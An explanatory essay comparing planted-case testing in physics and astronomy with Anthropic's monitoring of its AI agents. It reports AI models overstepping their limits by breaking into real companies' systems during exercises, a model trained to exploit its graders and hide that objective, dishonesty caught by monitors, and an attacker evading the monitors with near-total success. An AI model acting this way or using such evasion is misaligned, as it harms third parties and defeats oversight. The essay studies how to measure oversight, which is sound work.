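Physicists who search for dark matter use blind injection mainly for another purpose, to stop themselves from tuning an analysis to the natural cases. A search may end with only a handful of events that look like dark matter, and an analyst who can see them may be tempted to adjust the selection rules to remove or keep them.

One solution is to hide the part of the data where a signal would appear, but *Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* (2019), a thesis on the LUX experiment, points out that faults in the detector can then go unnoticed. LUX instead used *salting*, which means mixing fake events into the real data and letting analysts see all of it. Analysts aren't told which events are fake, so any event they want to remove as suspicious or hope is a discovery may have been planted.

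LUX was a tank holding 250 kilograms of liquid xenon, deep underground in South Dakota. A particle that hits a xenon atom produces a flash of light and frees some electrons, which produce a second flash. According to *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (Akerib, Alsum and colleagues, 2016), the team made its salt, or fake events, from flashes recorded during a calibration with radioactive hydrogen. They kept these recordings from the analysts and paired first and second flashes so that the ratio between them matched what dark matter would produce.

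The organisers drew four parameters at random within loose limits, including the total rate of fake events and the shape of their energy distribution, and kept them secret. Someone outside the collaboration held the times of the fake events and released them only after the team had fixed its selection rules, efficiency estimates and statistical models. According to the thesis, there were around 100 fakes.

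In *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018), the team replaced 393 real events with fakes, called salt, to hide the result. The collaboration could read the procedure but wasn't told how many events were replaced. The team wanted the number of fakes that passed the selection rules to be one to three times the largest signal it expected to be unable to rule out. In the end, 105 fakes and 401 real events passed.

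The CUORE experiment, which looks for a rare form of radioactive decay, needs to hide a peak at one energy. *End-to-End Data Analysis Methods for the CUORE Experiment* (2025) describes swapping a random 10–12.5% of events between that energy and a well-known peak nearby. The swap creates a false peak larger than any true one consistent with earlier experiments.

*Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) says that making convincing fakes is the hard part. If salt has a recognisable artefact, analysts can pick it out and the test is no longer blind, even if nobody leaks the list. LUX reduced that risk by building its fakes from real flashes. CUORE's method reduces it further, because the events are real and only their energies change.

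After LUX's unsealing, with the salt gone, the team noticed two groups of odd events among those that remained. In one, about 80% of the light from the first flash had reached a single sensor at the edge of the tank. In the other, the light pulse lasted too long and looked like a flash in the gas above the liquid. The team wrote two new rules to remove these events, even though the unsealing had already taken place.

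Akerib and colleagues disclose this and give a reasonable defence. They set the new rules using only calibration data, the rules keep more than 99% of genuine events, and the events they remove clearly didn't come from particles hitting the liquid. But the team decided to write these two rules after seeing which events were left, so the salt couldn't protect them from that influence as it had protected every earlier choice.

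### Blind audits of language models

AI companies have tried a similar exercise with whole models as the planted cases. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the automated graders used in its training, including by exploiting their known flaws. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how it had been instilled. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data, as well as converse with it, found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

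The exercise was blinded, but less fully than LIGO's, because the teams knew there was something to find. It therefore couldn't show how often they would wrongly flag an unaltered model. Giving some teams such a model without telling them would have tested that.

Anthropic's April 2026 document on Claude Mythos Preview reports that its assessment missed a deliberately misaligned model, although earlier exercises had found the ones planted in them. The miss is useful evidence of a gap in the assessment. The earlier successes are harder to interpret, because a handful of planted models can't show whether the assessment had become worse or the latest model was harder to catch.

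Hiding which model is planted also doesn't make that model realistic. A blind auditor can use the trace that Minder and colleagues found in narrowly trained models just as well as an informed one can.

### Keeping the secret, and what opening it costs

LIGO's *DARM recon* notes that its blind injections are "only blind by convention", because any member willing to break the rules can look up the evidence. This honour system may be enough for a collaboration with little to gain by cheating, but it would be a weak safeguard for a laboratory whose licence depends on the result.

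Secrecy can also make a real discovery harder to confirm. The first real gravitational wave reached LIGO on 14 September 2015, a few days before the official start of a run. No injection team was active, and a member of the 2010 team could say so within hours. Kanner and Weinstein point out that a few days later he might have been sworn to secrecy. Colleagues still asked to see the secret channel, found it empty, and then checked dozens of others in case a disgruntled insider had planted a signal. The 2010 exercise also helped, because LIGO reused its checklist and its arrangements for reviewing a detection.

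Organisers can forget a planted case. While reanalysing LIGO's old data, Fong and colleagues found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007. Their program estimated that noise would produce such a signal less than once in a billion years. They had already removed every injection on the public lists and checked LIGO's internal records for others. They then found a matching chirp in a channel that had recorded the forces on one of the mirrors at LIGO's Livingston site, and concluded that the signal was a badly formed blind injection that nobody had documented.

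The planted signal had gone unnoticed for 18 years because only Livingston was running, and older programs needed a match between two detectors. Anyone without access to that private channel could have mistaken it for a natural case, and perhaps used it to test other detectors. For the 2009–10 run, the Gravitational Wave Open Science Center's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections* does list the times of blind injections and of tests for them.

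A blind injection is wasted if the searchers learn of it too early. The 2009–10 run also included a steadier planted signal, like that of a spinning neutron star, which lasted about 20 days. Hayama reports that somebody revealed it before the analysis was finished. The existing programs couldn't have found such a short-lived signal without changing the length of data they examined. A search in a narrow range of frequencies found it afterwards, but by then the searchers knew it was there.

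Even when a planted case is revealed at the right time, it becomes a tuning case. Hayama concluded from the Big Dog that programs should check whether the noise is steady before estimating its level, and should handle more than one event in the same stretch of data. Both are sensible changes, but to find out whether they make Omega better at finding signals near glitches, developers would need new injections, chosen by someone else, near other kinds of glitches.

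## What the records of pipelines in use show

Few pipelines have records detailed enough to compare planted cases with natural ones. Two that do are the search for planets in data from the Kepler space telescope and the monitors that Anthropic runs on its own AI agents. As in other paired tests, somebody had already found most of the natural cases on record, so those cases are probably easier to detect.

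Suppose 100 natural cases exist, 60 of them obvious and 40 subtle. An earlier search found 57 of the obvious ones and 3 of the subtle ones. A new detector that catches 95% of obvious cases and 10% of subtle ones will catch about 91% of the 60 known cases but only 61% of all 100. Because testing on known natural cases usually overstates a detector's performance in this way, a poor result on them is more informative than a good one.

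### Kepler's automated vetter

The Kepler telescope recorded the brightness of about 200,000 stars over four years. A planet dims its star slightly each time it crosses in front, so a search program looked for dips that repeated at regular intervals. In the final run it found 32,534 such signals, most of which weren't planets. Many of the short-period signals came from variable stars or from pairs of stars that eclipse each other. Most of the long-period ones came from instrument noise.

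*Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017) describes how a program called the Robovetter sorted these signals for the mission's last catalogue. The program put each signal through a series of tests, most with a numerical threshold, and generally rejected any signal that failed a test. It accepted 4,034 signals as planet candidates.

The Kepler team planted simulated planets in its data to measure how many real ones the software would miss. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team added one simulated planet to each of 146,295 stars by altering the pixel data, before the software turned the pixels into brightness measurements. The search program found 45,281 of these planets. The team had made many of the others too faint to find, to see where the search began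 to fail.

The team also made planted negatives in two ways. First, it turned the brightness records upside down. A real planet then produced a brightening, which the search does not detect, while much of the instrument's noise looked similar. Second, it rearranged the four years of data, which broke up the regular spacing of real transits but preserved the noise within each year. After the team removed stars with known planets or eclipsing companions, the two methods yielded 28,735 false alarms.

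The Robovetter passed 85.2% of the injected planets that the search had found and rejected 99.6% of the simulated false alarms, all but 119.

### One set of cases for tuning and scoring

Thompson and colleagues had tuned the Robovetter on the same cases. They used an optimisation program to vary about ten thresholds, with the goal of passing 80% of the injected planets and rejecting every simulated false alarm. The program started from 2,000 random settings and kept the best result, which passed 79.9% of the planets and rejected 99.56% of the false alarms. The team then adjusted those thresholds by hand and reported the final rates on the same injected, inverted and rearranged data it had used for the optimisation.

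During tuning, the team tried to keep the recovery rate for long-period planets above 70%. It later reported recovering 76.7% of weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days around roughly Sun-like stars. That figure partly reflects the target the team had set on the same data.

Reusing the injected signals probably inflated the overall recovery rate very little. The rate was 85.2% on about 45,000 signals, which gives a standard error of 0.17 percentage points. Even if the team had picked the best of 2,000 equally good, independent versions of the pipeline, luck would have added only about 0.6 points. A fresh batch of injected planets would therefore have given almost the same figure.

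The rejection rate for false alarms needs more care, because a small error in it has large consequences. Thompson and colleagues estimate the catalogue's reliability, the share of candidates that aren't noise, as

R = 1 − (F / P) × (1 − E) / E

where P is the number of real signals the vetter passed, F is the number it rejected, and E is the share of simulated false alarms it rejected. For weak, long-period signals, E was 98.8% and R was about 37%. These figures imply that the vetter rejected roughly 50 signals for each one it passed, so the 1.2% of false alarms that got through made up most of the candidates.

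The estimate also depends on how the team made the false alarms. With only the inverted data, E was 98.5% and R, the estimated reliability, was 24%. With only the rearranged data, E was 0.6 points higher, at 99.1%, which roughly doubled R to 51%.

Neither method reproduces all the noise. Inversion leaves out the sudden drops in a pixel's sensitivity that follow a cosmic-ray hit. Rearranging the years produces too few of the false alarms caused by electronic interference that recurs with Kepler's 372-day orbit. Thompson and colleagues think the truth probably lies between the two estimates. After completing the analysis, the team made two more rearranged datasets, which could provide a fresh test for luck in the original sample. These datasets would still contain too few false alarms from the 372-day interference.

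### Hand adjustment against real planets

The injected planets were a poor match for the real ones, so the team didn't simply accept the optimiser's thresholds. It had drawn most of the injected planets' periods evenly between half a day and 500 days, so about nine-tenths were longer than 50 days. The real planets Kepler detected are heavily concentrated at short periods. An optimiser that counts every injected planet equally will reject short-period planets if that helps it keep more long-period ones.

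To correct for this, the team adjusted the thresholds using lists of confirmed planets and certified false positives, and some prominent individual candidates. This was sensible because it could expose a fault that no amount of injection from the same distribution would have revealed. But because the team tuned the vetter on the confirmed planets, its score on them is no longer an independent test.

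The Robovetter passed 98% of the 2,279 confirmed planets in the catalogue, rejecting 44, but passed 85.2% of the injected ones. The hand adjustment may explain a little of this difference, but most of it probably comes from the kinds of planet in each set. The team had concentrated the injected signals near the limit of what the search could detect, whereas astronomers can most easily confirm planets with strong signals. Earlier vetting had also already accepted many of the confirmed planets as candidates in previous Kepler catalogues. A fair comparison would match the two sets by period and signal strength.

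Twelve of the 44 planets, all with periods under 50 days, failed a test that compares the shape of a dip with the shapes of known transits. The team had set the test's threshold to remove more false alarms among long-period signals, and accepted that this would also remove some short-period planets.

Kepler-10b, a rocky planet that orbits its star in 0.84 days, was one of the planets that failed this test. An earlier stage of the software, which removes regular variations in a star's brightness, had distorted the shape of its transits. Injected planets went through the same software, so they could have revealed the problem. But only about one in a thousand had a period under a day, so even if the vetter had rejected all of these, the overall recovery rate would hardly have changed.

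Thompson and colleagues say careful inspection leaves no doubt that the vetter was wrong about the vast majority of the 44. They left its decisions in place because the recovery rate applies to the catalogue only if the software treats real and injected signals identically. If people had rescued Kepler-10b by hand, they would have had to inspect and rescue injected planets the same way. Adjusting a threshold doesn't cause this problem, since the new threshold applies to every signal.

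In *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates*, Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) suggest observing many candidates with other telescopes to check independently what share are planets. But they warn against using the results to change the catalogue.

The list of confirmed planets also contains doubtful cases. Astronomers had accepted many of the planets on statistical grounds, using only Kepler's observations. For three of these, a new test in the Robovetter suggested that the dips came from something other than the target star. Thompson and colleagues recommend re-examining the three, and some of the 44 apparent misses may be correct rejections.

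Real negatives were harder for the vetter than simulated ones. It passed 106 of 2,713 certified false positives (3.9%), compared with 0.4% of the simulated false alarms. However, the simulated false alarms imitate noise, while most of the 106 are strong signals, and the most common reason for certifying them as false was evidence of an eclipsing pair of stars. The team also injected signals from eclipsing pairs, but the 0.4% figure doesn't include them.

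### Planets missing from every test

The catalogue contains none of the confirmed planets that orbit a pair of stars. It lists their host stars as false positives because the stars eclipse each other. The search program needs dips that repeat regularly, but the timing and shape of these planets' transits vary as the two stars move.

The 2% rejection rate for confirmed planets doesn't measure this failure, because it covers only planets that reached the catalogue. The recovery rate for injected planets doesn't either, because the team injected only planets on circular orbits with regular transits. We know about the failure because astronomers found planets the pipeline had missed in Kepler's data by other means. Thompson and colleagues warn against using the catalogue to estimate how common planets of this kind are.

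Injected signals may also differ from real ones in subtler ways. Bryson and colleagues say they are confident in their assumption that the Robovetter judges injected signals as accurately as real ones. But they list features of real planets that the injected signals may lack and that might confuse the vetter: lopsided dips from non-circular orbits, irregular timing, and changes in brightness between transits. They also report that a group that re-examined rejected signals found several viable candidates among the small, long-period ones. This doesn't show that the recovery rate was wrong, because a vetter that passes only about three-quarters of injected planets in that range is expected to reject some real ones.

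The effect of an error in the recovery rate depends on how the rate is used. Astronomers estimate the true number of planets with a calculation much like the seeded-fault formula for bugs. They multiply the number of candidates by the reliability and divide by the recovery rate. Bryson and colleagues estimated that there are about 0.015 planets within 20% of Earth's size and orbital period for each star of the Sun's type or slightly cooler. Their estimate was 0.034 without the correction for reliability, and 0.012 without the correction for planets that the vetter wrongly rejected.

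If the vetter's sensitivity to such planets were 67% instead of 77%, the estimate would rise by about 15%, to roughly 0.017. That is well within its margin of error of 0.008 to 0.026. For this estimate, the planted negatives mattered much more than the planted planets.

As a consistency check, Thompson and colleagues also scored each signal by rerunning the vetter 10,000 times with slightly altered measurements and counting how often the signal passed. They kept only weak, long-period signals above a minimum score, and corrected the count for the reliability and recovery rate at that minimum. A minimum of 0.6 raised the reliability to 85% and left the recovery rate just above 50%, but the corrected number of planets stayed within about one standard error wherever they set the minimum.

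If injected planets lost points for reasons that didn't affect real ones, the corrected number would probably have drifted, so this is some evidence that the two behave alike. The evidence is weak because the range contains few candidates, which makes the standard error large. Bryson and colleagues found similar agreement for Earth-like planets after imposing a minimum score of 0.9. They attributed it to extrapolation, because no small planets were left in that range, so both estimates relied on the trend among larger planets with shorter periods.

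### Anthropic's monitors

Anthropic's staff use Claude models for a large part of their work, and other copies of Claude later read the transcripts for signs of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) includes detection rates for a monitor that reads the agent's instructions and responses. An early version gave its verdict immediately, and Anthropic revised it to reason first.

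| Transcripts | Flagged by early version | Flagged by revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Made by staff in an internal attack exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real, with reckless behaviour or a security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| SHADE-Arena side tasks, agent not reasoning at length | 89% | 94% |
| SHADE-Arena side tasks, agent reasoning at length | 94% | 97% |
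| Minimal-LinuxBench, 69 successful side tasks | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard, 20 transcripts | 90% | 87% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The revised monitor caught more of the synthetic transcripts but only five of the seven real ones, down from six. Seven cases are too few to show whether it got worse, since the 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 7 runs from about 29% to 96%. If the revision had cut sensitivity from 90% to 70%, we would expect a fall from about six to about five, but chance could easily produce the same fall with no change in sensitivity. Anthropic also doesn't say that it tuned the monitor on the synthetic transcripts, so the table isn't evidence that it did.

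Someone or something had to notice the seven real transcripts before they could be included in the test. Anthropic says that people or systems outside the monitoring pipeline had often flagged such transcripts. Using them is better than testing a monitor on transcripts it had already caught, but the selection probably still favours conspicuous behaviour.

The revised monitor may catch more planted cases partly because it flags more traffic overall. It flagged more than three times as much ordinary traffic as the early version. Anthropic would need to compare the two versions at the same false positive rate to tell how much of the improvement comes from better detection rather than a looser threshold.

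The results also depended heavily on who made the planted cases. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system. Of ten medium-effort strategies, about half largely failed to get past the early monitor, and the equivalent of seven and a half largely failed against the revised one. Both versions caught close to 0% against the best strategy, while the recovery rate on the synthetic transcripts was 100%.

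The revised version caught some attacks that had beaten the early one, and this improvement is probably real. METR's tester had worked mostly against the early version, which could have favored the revised one, because people who attack one detector repeatedly find weaknesses that its replacement may not share. But Anthropic says the attacks that beat only the early version hadn't come from repeated attempts against either.

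A second monitor reads only the agent's responses, including its reasoning. It flagged 96% and 97% of two sets of transcripts from SHADE-Arena but only 72% of a set of synthetic single responses. In some of the responses it missed, the model had considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Anthropic wanted the monitor to flag clear cases of this, but another tester might not have counted them as positives.

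Monitoring also caught the deliberately misaligned model that had got through Anthropic's audit.

### A second stage that discards most flags

Anthropic's researchers can read only a few dozen cases a week, so a second stage filters the monitors' flags and summarises the most worrying. This stage discards about 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads both instructions and responses. A person sees a transcript only if a monitor flags it and the second stage keeps it, and the rates in the table cover only the first stage.

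To test the second stage, Anthropic put the five transcripts from its internal attack exercise into a day's traffic. The pipeline surfaced four of them. This gives a very imprecise estimate of the detection rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to over 99%. It is much better evidence that the filter can tell serious flags from trivial ones. If the filter had kept 5% of flags at random, the chance of at least four of the five surviving would have been about 3 in 100,000.

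The test result applies only to the filter as it was that day. Anthropic says it regularly updates the exact filters without checking the effect on recall, and it didn't run a similar test on the second stage for the other monitor. Christiansen and colleagues ran a new injection experiment for almost every recent version of the Kepler software and found significant differences in how many planets the resulting catalogues missed. They warn that a recovery rate measured on one version shouldn't be applied to another.

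Two natural cases showed that the second stage can drop incidents that the first stage has flagged. In both, Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs running on Anthropic's computers, and the second stage didn't pass the incident on to a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour, though Anthropic would have liked to see these cases too. A test of the first stage alone would have counted both as successes.

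The pipeline also caught natural cases, including several of the most important dangerous actions during the model's deployment and several instances of dishonesty that nothing else had detected. The dishonesty cases are especially useful because they show that the monitors find some things other methods miss. They don't provide a detection rate, since nobody knows how many similar cases both the monitors and the other methods missed.

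### Three real incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by one outside partner. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic then ran several monitors on the transcripts of three of the incidents to see what they would have caught.

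The offline monitor, a newer version of the kind described in April, would have missed one of the three incidents. It flagged about 50% of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's. April's revised monitor flagged 1% of ordinary traffic, so a rate that low might not have stood out. Anthropic considered the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying of the four. The monitor would have flagged the third incident, which involved an internal research model, but Anthropic thinks it could easily have missed it.

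Catching two out of three incidents is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The incidents also differ from the synthetic transcripts in April's table in many ways besides being real, and the monitor had changed since then, so the gap between 100% and 67% does not measure the effect of tuning. Still, the one miss shows that a monitor of this kind can overlook a serious natural case, even if its predecessor did well on planted ones.

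The classifier that blocks risky actions in Anthropic's coding product would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic counts this as stopping two of the three incidents. The offline monitor and this classifier failed on different incidents, so using both would have caught all three, but three incidents are too few to show that each generally catches what the other misses.

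Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity work would have blocked all three incidents. They triggered on the instructions, which described an offensive exercise, before the model had done anything wrong, so they would presumably also have blocked a model that behaved perfectly in the same exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use the classifiers in such exercises because they flag so much.

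Anthropic also reports that the live monitors it recently built to detect sandbox escape attempts catch these behaviours reliably. If it designed them with these incidents in mind, they had an advantage that the offline monitor lacked. The offline monitoring, which Anthropic plans to make more robust, will soon have the same advantage. Anthropic has already added a classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these, so these three incidents are now tuning cases.

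Anthropic's pre-release tests of its models had also given no warning of misconduct this severe. Anthropic says it had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. As with the planets with two suns, nobody had planted this kind of case. Anthropic has since added such exercises to its standard tests.

### Finding the same four incidents again

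Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The scan left out some transcripts in which a model did have internet access. Anthropic found these in August, while collecting material for an independent investigation by METR, and one of them contained the fourth incident, from January.

It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

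Finding the four incidents again is weak evidence that the search would find unknown ones, because its designers already knew about all four. If an early version had missed one, they would probably have noticed, corrected the search and run it again. Anthropic doesn't say whether that happened, but either way a finished search that missed a known incident would have been surprising.

Even if the designers hadn't known about the incidents, catching four out of four would show with 95% confidence only that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents (0.05^(1/4)). Even that figure is too high, because all four came from one partner's misconfigured exercises and are closer to a single family than to four independent cases.

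The seeded-fault formula would be falsely reassuring here. Two searches each found the same four incidents, so the formula gives an estimated total of four, with none missed. But it assumes that all incidents are equally easy to find, and that assumption fails because these four were known in advance.

The second scan found no new incidents, which is more informative than its finding the old ones. The first scan missed the fourth incident because it didn't cover the right transcripts, and the second covered about 3,400 times as many. This result doesn't show how often Claude overlooks an incident in a transcript it reviews.

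Anthropic could measure how many cases its search misses by planting some. In simulated versions of the exercises, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Mixing those transcripts into the 481 million, without telling the people who run the search, would show how many pass both stages. The simulated runs have artefacts of their own, but the test would at least give a recovery rate. METR's investigation may also help, because its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. If METR searched without relying on Anthropic's list and found the same four incidents, that would be much stronger evidence that the list is complete.

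### What outsiders can't work out

GovAI argues that companies publish too little for anyone else to judge their offline monitoring. It knew of only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published anything about it. It criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach human review. The April document does contain one such figure, four out of five, but the test was too small to settle the matter.

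OpenAI says it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and sends more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. It also reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that the second result means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. In the example with 60 obvious and 40 subtle cases, the employees would play the role of the earlier search, and a monitor could flag everything they found while missing nearly all the subtle cases. An outsider would also need to know how many transcripts the employees had flagged, because flagging all of five is far weaker evidence than flagging all of 500.

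GovAI recommends that companies report four figures:

1. the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review;
3. the share of those that the reviewers escalate;
4. the time between an attack and its detection.

Multiplying the first three figures gives roughly the share of attacks that lead to a response. If a company monitors 95% of outputs, its pipeline sends 80% of the attacks in them to a person, and reviewers escalate 90% of those, then about 68% of attacks lead to a response. A company that published only a first-stage detection rate of 98% would give a very different impression. The calculation assumes that attacks are no more common in unmonitored traffic than elsewhere, but an attacker who knew about the gaps could concentrate attacks there.

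The fourth figure matters because offline monitors read transcripts after the agent has acted. The delay can last months, as when Anthropic, by its own record, discovered January's incident in August.

GovAI's fifth recommendation is that synthetic attacks should resemble the real attacks a company might face, because the second and third figures are informative only if they do. This recommendation is the hardest to check, because no company has many real attacks for comparison. Companies could at least publish their monitors' results on every natural case they know of, as Anthropic did with its seven transcripts and three incidents, and say how each case was found.

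They could also say whether they used the synthetic attacks to tune the monitor. GovAI's five recommendations do not include this disclosure. Thompson and colleagues published the Robovetter's code, its thresholds and its measurements of every injected, inverted and rearranged signal, so other astronomers can see how the team tuned it and test different settings. A company may have good reason to keep its monitor's prompt secret from the models it watches, but it could still disclose how many rounds of changes it made after looking at the results, and whether the published rate comes from attacks it had set aside before making those changes.
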